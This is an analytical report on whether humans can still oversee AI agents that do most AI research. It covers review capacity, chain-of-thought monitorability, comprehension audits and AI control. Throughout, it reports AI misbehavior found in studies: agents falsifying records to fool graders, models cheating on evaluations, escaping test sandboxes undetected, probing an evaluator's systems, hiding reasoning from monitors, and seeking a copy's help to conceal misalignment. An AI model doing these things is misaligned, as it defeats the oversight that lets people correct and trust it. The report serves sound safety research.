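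The checks meant to contain the models and catch misbehavior early failed in every case. Record-keeping and disclosure worked much better, but they do more to limit the damage from the next incident than from the current one. Early warning would have helped the victims most, but neither company gave them any.

### What the disclosed cases can't show

People know about these incidents because somebody noticed them and a company decided to publish them, so they are a poor guide to how often such incidents happen. Dividing four cases by 481 million transcripts doesn't give the rate of serious misbehavior, since the search of those transcripts could have missed some. The search did find all four known cases again, which is mildly reassuring. But those cases all came from evaluations built by the same partner, so they are weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of misbehavior.

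The detection times have a similar bias. An undiscovered incident has no detection time, and it may already have gone unnoticed for longer than any in the table. The average for known cases is therefore likely to be too low. In July, Anthropic's longest known delay was about three months, but by September the January case had raised it to about seven.

The sample is especially likely to miss a model that hid its actions well. The agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to falsify records to fool an automated grader, and METR saw no sign that they were trying to fool people. METR accepts that successful tampering on a larger scale might not show up in the transcripts, though it would have expected to see some intermediate attempts.

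Silence from other companies does not mean that their checks are better. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't search. Published accounts can also be incomplete. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI still had not disclosed everything after its August report.

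METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. That would make companies easier to compare, provided they all searched equally hard. It would also put honest companies at a disadvantage, and METR is aware of this. While drafting its report on OpenAI, it worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. METR says this worry affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

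## How much of AI research do humans still direct?

Agents now write most of the code at the leading developers and do a growing share of the other research work. Before June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organization together ran for fewer hours than its people worked, according to *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026). By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labor. In November, the figure was 5.7, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026).

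OpenAI counts eight hours of running time as one workday, so 5.7 agent workdays come to about 46 hours, slightly less than two agents would run in 24 hours. Running time is a poor guide to how much useful work the agents did, though it gives a better idea of how much activity somebody may need to check.

### How automation changes the need for oversight

Automation can widen or narrow the oversight gap by changing how much oversight AI research needs or how much people can provide. Chan and colleagues call the amount needed "oversight demand". They consider only whether it rises or falls, because people disagree about how much oversight is enough. Their framework can therefore show whether the gap is growing or shrinking, but not how large it is.

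Automation can increase the need for human oversight. Agents work faster than people, so they produce more code, experiments and decisions that someone may need to check. They may also make more errors, for instance because training rewarded them for gaming a test or because an attacker tampered with their training data. If automation speeds up progress, each decision also matters more, since approving the next model could mean approving a much bigger jump in capability than it does today.

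Automating AI research can also reduce people's capacity to oversee it. A company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could check the work, and a handful of them may make the most dangerous decisions. The researchers who remain write less code and may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. The results may also be harder to understand, for example if they rely on new mathematics.

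But automation can also narrow the gap. Agents leave detailed records, and a company can monitor them continuously in a way that employees would never accept. AI can help build better monitoring tools, and agents may eventually make fewer mistakes than people. Chan and colleagues compare this to programming languages. Most programmers no longer write the low-level instructions that a computer executes. A program called a compiler produces them, which lets people write more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend. The comparison is encouraging only if agents become nearly as dependable as compilers, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were far less dependable than that.

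Researchers could use the time they save for oversight or for making models more capable. Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that safety work has grown. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that contributions to safety and alignment, which OpenAI tallied in workweeks, rose 77 percent between January and September. This was the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracked. OpenAI attributes it partly to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of the Hugging Face incident. But agents' running time grew much faster, more than tripling relative to human labor between the end of May and mid-August.

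### What to measure

Chan and colleagues propose metrics to track these changes, including some for how much of the research AI does. A company can test its models on research tasks, run randomized trials that compare human and AI performance, and ask staff how much more productive they feel with AI. It can also track how many researchers it employs, how they spend their time, how it divides its computing power, and what share of its research budget goes to capital such as chips. If that share rises while headcount falls, AI is probably replacing researchers. A rise in the share alone would be weak evidence of this, since chips may have become more expensive.

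Other metrics concern oversight more directly. They cover the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, the defects that reviewers miss, the permissions a company's agents have, and how often AI systems subvert the company's controls. Chan and colleagues want people to read the metrics together. For example, they suggest that it could be a significant concern if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while the number of defects in AI-generated work was rising.

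Some of this information is commercially sensitive, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only industry-wide totals. Outside researchers could estimate headcount and computing power from public sources.

The most useful metrics for oversight are among the hardest to collect. To count missed defects, a company has to search old work for them, and Chan and colleagues rate this metric the most laborious of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. Headcount and spending are much easier to collect. The companies have so far published far more about how much their agents do than about how often their reviewers miss defects.

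### Handoff

Pistillo and colleagues at the AI safety organization Apollo Research call the ongoing delegation of AI research to agents "handoff". Handoff is complete once agents develop their own successors and no human directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes the work. The researchers track the delegation of execution, review and decision-making separately.

Humans have handed off execution more than any other part of AI research. As of November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Anthropic also rates its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least "collaborates", meaning agents do large chunks under close human direction. In 26 percent, up from less than 1 percent in February, AI "leads", meaning agents do most of a task from a general request while people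 supervise, correct and approve. Anthropic found no measured category of work in which Claude was fully autonomous.

Pistillo and colleagues report that people review less than 0.01 percent of agents' activity. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 million to 100 million. Automated systems then filter and summarize the flagged transcripts, and people read about 50, at most 0.0001 percent of the total.

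These percentages are alarming, but they cover only dedicated safety review. They leave out researchers who review an agent's work by reading its results or rejecting its code. Anthropic's numbers also come only from its most-used internal platform. The share of agents' work that some person looks at must be higher, though nobody has published it.

Automation is least advanced in decision-making. Pistillo and colleagues distinguish between setting the direction of research and authorizing steps that would be costly or hard to reverse, such as a large training run or a release. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction. Senior staff still make the decisions on training runs and releases. The report's own summary, however, describes safety assessments and deployment decisions as "increasingly handed off to AI agents". This claim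 is based on the rise to 26 percent, but by Anthropic's definition people still approve the results of that work.

According to the summary, companies expect to complete handoff between 2027 and 2028. OpenAI's stated goal, an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that can work under human supervision, would fall short of complete handoff.

Pistillo and colleagues make a better case for why the pressure to hand off decisions will grow. A process can't run faster than its slowest stage allows. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, makes this precise:

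speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that agents take over and s is how many times faster they do it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents work 100 times as fast as people. If they take over 90 percent of the work, the whole process becomes about 9 times as fast. At 95 percent it becomes 17 times as fast, and at 99 percent about 50 times. The last few human tasks are therefore the most tempting to remove, and they are likely to include the important approvals. Anthropic reports that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person to respond.

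Pistillo and colleagues want companies to report to the government on how far they have handed research over to AI. The reports would include the share of planted flaws that both AI monitors and people miss, and the time from an agent's action to a fix. In one case at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Companies would also report how much computing power agents can use without permission, which decisions they reserve for people, and whether an agent has ever made one of those decisions anyway.

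### What OpenAI and Google measured

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on how well agents do research tasks. It uses an AI classifier to review researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. Its September analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

OpenAI updated the figures and changed parts of the method in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). EconoTimes reports that agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23 percent in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models and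 serve them to users.

The rise is large, but it may not all come from better agents. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers learned to pick tasks that agents do well, and understate it if they began delegating more ambitious ones. The 46 percent also applies only to tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so it doesn't mean that agents could do 46 percent of all research work.

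The remaining 54 percent includes tasks that agents completed with help. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The high score for monitoring is encouraging because monitoring is part of oversight, but people still need to watch a monitor that fails or needs help about one time in five.

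An outside test also suggests that agents can't yet replace a researcher. The research organization Epoch AI gave six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of employees, according to its *Our latest work*. Epoch doesn't train frontier models, so its tasks differ from OpenAI's, but it had less reason than OpenAI to choose tasks that suit agents.

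OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It sorted AI agents' output into six kinds of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is limited evidence of human direction, because a plan may take a few hundred words while the code it leads to takes millions. Agents could therefore shape the direction of research without spending much of their output on it.

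Google DeepMind was more cautious in its October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon*, which found that AI was taking over some parts of AI research but that people remained involved. Being involved can mean anything from typing one instruction to rewriting half the code, so this finding alone doesn't show how much of the research people still direct.

The same report found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. Amdahl's law shows how faster coding can have little effect on the total. If coding took 30 percent of researchers' time, another invented number, making it 100 times as fast would make the whole process only 1.4 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for chips to run experiments, and somebody would have to interpret the results.

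The next month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains that the term here covers AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. This meaning is much looser than AI building its successors without people. His remark therefore doesn't contradict the finding that people remain involved, but it is harder to reconcile with the finding of no significant speed-up.

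### Is research getting faster?

Anthropic's evidence on speed points the other way from Google's. Pistillo and colleagues cite a METR assessment that found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that its internal AI systems were probably contributing. Progress is easiest to measure on well-specified tasks, so research as a whole may not have sped up as much.

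People also disagree about how much higher staff productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling its rate of progress this way would take about ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had observed, or roughly a fortyfold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very skeptical of this estimate and guesses that people working about five times as fast would be enough, so a fourfold gain would already bring Anthropic close to doubling its rate of progress. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* had earlier criticized Anthropic's reasoning in this area, finding that the company's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low.

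Experts had disagreed for some time about how much of AI research humans still direct. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a workshop on whether AI companies were heading for full automation and a rapid acceleration, or simply using better software. Since then, the evidence for automation has become much stronger than the evidence for acceleration. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, a report by the think tank IFP on proposals to slow automated research, similarly found empirical support for rapid progress toward full automation, but less understanding of how much faster capabilities would then improve.

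The amount of agent activity matters for oversight even if progress doesn't speed up. A thousand failed experiments may add nothing to a model's abilities, but any one of them could damage a system or leak data.

### How much could researchers review?

If a researcher who spends all day reviewing can get through two agent workdays, and agents produce 5.7 agent workdays per researcher, the researcher can review 35 percent of the agents' work. If agents' output doubles and reviewing gets no faster, the share falls to 18 percent, and after a second doubling to 9 percent. OpenAI's agent output per researcher rose by 84 percent between mid-August and November. At that pace, two doublings would take about seven months, although a shortage of chips could slow this down.

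This calculation is generous, because a researcher who reviews all day has no time to direct anything. To keep reviewing 35 percent after two doublings, people would have to review four times as fast. AI tools could help, but then people would have to rely on the tools' judgment.

If people can't review everything, they can check a random sample. With 9 percent coverage, a fault that occurs in a single piece of work has a 9 percent chance of landing in the sample. A fault that recurs in 10 pieces of work has a much better chance of showing up at least once:

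1 − 0.91¹⁰ = 61 percent

This assumes the reviewer always recognizes the fault when they see it. If they recognize it only half the time, the chance falls to 37 percent. Random sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find an agent's recurring faults but a poor way to catch a single disastrous act.

Reviewers can also start with the riskiest work. If 5 percent of agents' output is high-risk, such as changes to monitoring software or to the data used to train the next model, the researcher reviews all of that first and spends the remaining time on a random sample of the rest.

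| Agent workdays per researcher per day | Share reviewed if chosen at random | High-risk work reviewed | Other work reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (OpenAI, November 2026) | 35% | 100% | 32% |
| 11.4 (assumed) | 18% | 100% | 13% |
| 22.8 (assumed) | 9% | 100% | 4% |
| 45.6 (assumed) | 4% | 88% | 0% |

If the high-risk category contains 80 percent of the serious faults, a researcher who starts with the riskiest work would see 81 percent of them after two doublings, compared with 9 percent if the same effort went into random sampling. This gain depends on sorting the work correctly. If the high-risk category contained only 40 percent of the serious faults, the researcher would see 42 percent. By the third doubling, the researcher could no longer keep up with the high-risk work.

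OpenAI and Anthropic already prioritize human review by risk, using AI monitors to flag what people should check. Outside testers have planted faults to see what the monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of the people who review the flags, although other industries routinely run such tests. Airport security managers in the United States insert images of fake weapons into live X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. Human reviewers could also run out of time in an emergency. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and Anthropic's reviewers kept to their usual 50 a week, they would need almost two years to review them all. They could surely work faster in a crisis, but nobody knows how much faster.

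### When a person approves nearly everything

Companies often describe oversight as having "a human in the loop", which usually means that an agent can't take some step until a person approves it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) says that international scientists have called for a rule that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. It adds that it is unclear what counts as meaningful approval. If clicking a button counts, a company could comply with the rule while agents made every important decision.

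A high approval rate doesn't prove that this has happened. If an agent makes 100 proposals and 5 are bad, a reviewer who studies them and rejects those 5 approves 95 percent. A reviewer who rejects 5 at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, only one in 20 bad proposals. Planting some bad proposals would quickly show which kind of reviewer a company has.

There is reason to expect some of the second kind. Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which AI agents had covert instructions to favor a particular option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. Some might have chosen it anyway, so the figure alone doesn't measure how much the agents changed people's choices. But the trial shows that people can make the final choice and still reliably deliver the result somebody else wanted.

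Even a careful reviewer who only approves or rejects proposals is checking the research rather than directing it, because they can't choose an option the agent never proposed. An agent could propose ten sound experiments on making models more capable and none on making them safer, and a reviewer who judged each on its merits would approve them all. To keep directing the work, people have to set the questions themselves or regularly ask for alternatives. They also have to understand the proposals, and comprehension audits try to measure whether they do.

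By this standard, people still direct most frontier research, as far as the companies' own accounts show. The researchers in the Anthropic project did almost none of the work but chose its direction, so they directed it more than someone who approves an agent's plans all day. Whether that lasts depends partly on which decisions companies refuse to delegate. Anthropic is considering a requirement that people review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more of the research, but it hasn't said which ones.

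## Can people check work they cannot fully follow?

Even if people had time to look at everything agents produce, they would still have to understand it. Nobody can predict what a model will do by reading its weights, so overseers rely on three features of today's models. The models write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, they mostly behave in tests as they do in real use, and researchers can partly interpret the numbers the models compute while running. Later models may lack one or more of these features.

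In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how long the features are likely to last. They wrote the report for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, after interviewing 25 experts from AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities. They found that existing methods "largely work well for today's AI systems", according to AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Jordan Taylor (2026), giving a personal view, called current oversight "pretty decent".

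They were much less confident about the future and identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. For example, developers might adopt designs that reason in internal states instead of text, or that store memories in a form people can't read. They were unsure about any single route, but expected oversight to degrade unless developers act. Few developers routinely track the relevant features, so some of the loss could go unnoticed.

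The experts disagreed about how much this matters, partly over whether overseers could rely on watching only a model's actions. That works when an action is obviously harmful, such as deleting a security log. It works less well for AI research, where a sabotaged experiment can look like an ordinary mistake. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that read a model's reasoning outperform those that see only its actions.

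Methods that look inside a model are the natural fallback, but they aren't ready. Some companies have begun to use the simplest kind, called probes, which search a model's internal activity for patterns linked to a particular behavior. More advanced methods are still experimental.

### Reasoning that models don't write down

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked these features in models that AISI tested before release. They found that many were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". AISI published the results on December 2, 2026, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*.

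One test measured how hard a math problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to the Chinese news site iFeng (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems that would take about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works best when the model can't do the task without writing that reasoning down. The test covered only competition math, but a model that can do more without written reasoning has less need to write out a harmful plan.

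AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models would do this unprompted.

A third test used simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach. AISI told models to try to escape while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards escaped unnoticed in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried. Earlier models did so in less than 15 percent, and a newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, did so in 32 percent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

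The 45 percent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which were 64 percent of the total. Over all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16 percent of the time. Because the 16 percent figure counts refusals as runs without an undetected escape, the 45 percent figure is a better guide to how well the monitor would work against a model that didn't refuse.

As recently as March 2026, OpenAI found its models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But its later safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about misbehavior than that of earlier models. Google DeepMind has admitted something similar about Gemini 4 Argon.

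OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examined two abilities that make models harder to monitor: reasoning without writing it down, and controlling what their written reasoning contains. The first ability improved as base models got better at predicting text, and with some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text generated by other models could increase the second. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how well monitoring would work, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

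The link to text prediction is the hardest part of this finding to address, because pretraining is meant to make models predict text well, so a developer can't fix the problem by dropping one bad practice. draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the link in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and asks all leading developers to publish what the link looks like in their own models.

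### Can developers keep reasoning readable?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) anticipated some of these problems. It warned that more reinforcement learning could make reasoning drift away from readable language. It also warned that training a model's final answers to look good could make the reasoning behind them look good too, whether or not it is accurate. Even using a monitor to find and fix faulty training tasks, the paper said, could over many training runs favor models whose reasoning doesn't set off the monitor.

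The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. It also recommends that they publish tests of how readable and accurate their models' reasoning is. These norms should help keep written reasoning honest, but they do little about reasoning that a model never writes.

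Developers could also train models directly to produce readable reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a method that rewards a model when its reasoning contains information about its answer. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. The method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models without that problem. This is good evidence that some lost monitorability can be recovered. But a model trained this way can still work without writing useful reasoning, and the tested models were set up for experiments and were not the most capable ones.

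If training can't solve the problem, developers may have to choose between a more capable model and one they can monitor. Winter (2026) argues in *Suspicious Minds* that they shouldn't make a model more capable in ways that make it harder for people to scrutinize. If only one company followed this rule, it could fall behind less careful rivals.

*Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year, OpenAI will very probably no longer be able to rely on reading a model's reasoning as it does now. AISI is less pessimistic and still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

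### When the model recognizes the test

Overseers can learn from a test how a model will behave in real use only if it behaves the same way in both. In 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. iFeng also reports that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told a monitor was watching.

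The 96 percent is not a rate of deception, because a model that suspects a test may still behave normally. But such suspicion makes good results harder to interpret. If a company retrains a model that misbehaved and the new version passes every test, the training may have removed the fault or taught the model to behave well whenever it suspects a test. If the model would certainly pass in either case, the result gives no reason to think one is more likely than the other.

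Sometimes a model spoils a test more directly, by cheating. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods the tasks ruled out. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

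METR's estimate of a model's ability varied greatly depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR normally counts these as failures, which can understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the task honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Counting them as successes overstates its ability if the model could solve the task only by cheating. Excluding them avoids both errors, but it removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which matter most to the estimate.

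| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given, since the tests aren't reliable at this length |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 48 hours, this test couldn't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed them. METR did conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on OpenAI's scores from other tests and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

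Other evaluators have the same problem. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that in UK AISI's hacking tests, asking the models afterwards didn't reliably reveal the cheating. The models described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of cases. In one test, which UK AISI had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's own evaluation systems.

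METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had caught the misbehavior and told METR about it, which suggests that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting both safer and harder to monitor. Overseers can't tell from behavior alone which of these changes explains a clean record.

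### Can the researchers explain their own work?

Even if people can't fully understand a model, they can understand the code, data and experiments that produced it. But they seem to understand these less than they used to. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, cites randomized experiments on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well than those who did not, and on average they did not finish significantly faster. The paper also examines public AI projects on GitHub. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 percent of the earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent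 for other code.

Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers write about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over nearly three times as much code. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples. Fewer comments for the amount of code could mean that the code has improved, but the pattern also fits the simple explanation that reviewers have limited attention.

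Comprehension audits would test understanding directly. Outside auditors would spend long enough inside a company to learn how it works and follow its research as it happens. They would then choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how the company trains models. Even if agents had done nearly all the work, the people who directed it and accepted the results would have to account for it.

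The auditors would study the code, results and records before telling the team about the meeting. They would give short notice so that the team couldn't learn the material first. The meeting might last 90 minutes and would resemble a doctoral oral exam. The researchers could use AI to find and display their work, but not to analyze it or answer questions.

The team would need to thoroughly understand the contribution's design, how its software behaves, and how and why the team made the main decisions. It would also need to know the findings well and show that it had examined the results carefully. For each important point, someone on the team would have to answer adequately, but it needn't be the same person every time. Auditors would assess what the team understood when it approved the work, not what it had learned since.

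The auditors would then give a grade, which the team could appeal.

| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Acceptable understanding of everything examined | None, though auditors may suggest improvements |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a part that isn't critical | The team must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or a pattern of poor understanding in something important | Work on the contribution stops, and the company can't release any system that depends on it, even for internal use |
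| Unable to assess | The meeting didn't happen in time | The same restrictions until it does |

After repeated failures, the responsible unit would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. An appeal would not lift the restrictions, so a mistaken grade could delay sound work.

A company wouldn't have to audit everything. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits would have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure:

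1 − 0.75¹⁷ = 99 percent

If 5 percent of contributions would fail an audit, auditors would need to check 90 at random to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. Random audits would probably miss a single badly understood change, so auditors would also have to choose some contributions because they looked risky.

Nobody has tried the audits at a frontier developer, so the grading is untested. Auditors who depend on a company for money or access may hesitate to fail it. Staff may also be blamed for work that nobody could have followed at the pace their managers wanted. To prevent this, the proposal would ban retaliation and make the organization responsible for fixing any gap.

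The audits wouldn't require researchers to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry normally knows, because with current science everyone would fail a stricter test. A team could therefore pass every audit and still be unable to explain its model's worst behavior. The audits would show whether people still understand the research, which they need to do to direct it, but not whether the resulting model is safe.

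### Can AI help people check AI?

Companies already use AI to check AI, partly because agents produce far more than people can read. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) notes that AI companies, outside organizations and governments all use models as monitors. A pseudonymous OpenAI researcher said they had "no choice but to ask another astra" to read the first one's output.

The wider research problem, called scalable oversight, is how people with limited time and ability can supervise systems that may be better than they are at the task. One approach is to have a second model criticize the first model's work. A reviewer might need a week to find an error in a long program, but only a few minutes to confirm it once the critic has pointed to the right line.

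An AI critic helps a reviewer most when it finds an error. If it reports none, the reviewer still doesn't know whether the work is sound or the critic missed a problem. Bodkin and colleagues report progress on scalable oversight in limited settings, but found no documented case of a frontier developer using its formal methods in production. Companies do use AI critics and monitors, but Bodkin and colleagues treat these as aids to human review rather than replacements for it.

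AI can also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards. The strongest methods significantly reduced the misbehavior while largely preserving the models' general abilities. These methods also worked on a test the agents hadn't trained against, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

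For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to develop methods, and the agents' best methods beat the researchers' ideas. Eight hours is short for a research project, so agents may not be better at alignment research in general. But the result shows that they can do useful work when a benchmark already measures the fault, because they could try a method, see the score and try again. Nobody has a benchmark for a fault that people haven't yet noticed.

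Much of the work that people still do has no such score. To direct research, they have to decide which ideas are worth trying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can make this kind of judgment about AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the research proposals. Experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. In the final test, a model has to pick the proposal that the researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs.

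Claude Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the researchers on 60 percent of the pairs. Guessing would give about 50 percent. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77 percent of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so even the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Being good at other tasks doesn't seem to help much. Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general agent tests. The margin of error is too wide to rank the models.

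People also find the task hard. Before discussing the proposals, the researchers agreed only an estimated 53 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 77 percent when Baig and colleagues kept only judgments that the researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points. The models therefore struggled with 92 pairs that were relatively clear to experts. On closer pairs, the experts might not have provided a reliable answer to compare the models' answers with.

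There are reasons not to dismiss the models. Fable 5 reached 69 percent on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when both proposals addressed the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each one answered it. A reader commented on *TASTE* that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance. By this reader's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 wrote very little reasoning and couldn't search the web. More time might help both. Also, the test measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong about which research would prove useful.

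Current evidence favors giving AI the checks that have clear answers, such as whether an experiment ran as planned or whether a training method reduced a known fault, but it gives little support for letting models decide which safety research to do.

### Do similar models miss the same faults?

One objection to using AI to check AI is that a company's monitor is often closely related to the agent it watches, so both may have learned the same mistakes. Adding a second monitor also helps little if it tends to miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of serious faults. If they make their mistakes independently, only 1 percent of faults get past both. But if the second misses 80 percent of the faults that the first one missed, 8 percent get past both.

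One of Anthropic's monitors accepted Mythos 5's repeated, mistaken statements that it was in a simulation, an error the monitor was supposed to catch. The two models may have shared a tendency to dismiss signs that a situation was real, or the monitor may simply have taken the statements at face value.

Models might also cooperate against their overseers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists a weak monitor and collusion between monitor and model among the ways monitoring can fail. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to have another copy hide evidence make collusion harder to dismiss, although they don't show that a monitor would agree to such a request.

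Defenders of AI monitors can answer the simplest version of the objection by pointing out that a monitor doesn't have to be independent to be useful. If people can review only a small fraction of agents' work, a monitor that catches 90 percent of faults is a large improvement, even if a second one adds almost nothing. A monitor also has a different job from the agent. It can compare what the agent wrote with what the agent did, so it may catch a mistake it would have made itself.

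Companies can also make their checks less alike. They can use another developer's model as the monitor, although it may have been trained on much of the same text and share some faults. Checks that don't rely on a language model should differ more. For example, the security alert at AISI worked whether or not a monitor would have flagged the model's behavior.

Some researchers go further and assume that a model may be trying to defeat the checks. Their methods, known as AI control, are meant to prevent harm even then, for example by blocking or undoing suspicious actions. These methods should work better against collusion. But Bodkin and colleagues point out that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that control is sufficient for a powerful model that may be misaligned. Somebody also has to understand the code of the control software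 itself.

Not everyone wants people to stay involved. Bodkin and colleagues describe a research agenda that aims to fully automate AI research, without human inspection, and a startup called Recursive that embraces recursive self-improvement and uses automated review to detect cheating. Both the agenda's proponents and Recursive acknowledge that safety remains an open research problem. Bodkin and colleagues see no reason to accept AI review alone as adequate until that problem is solved.

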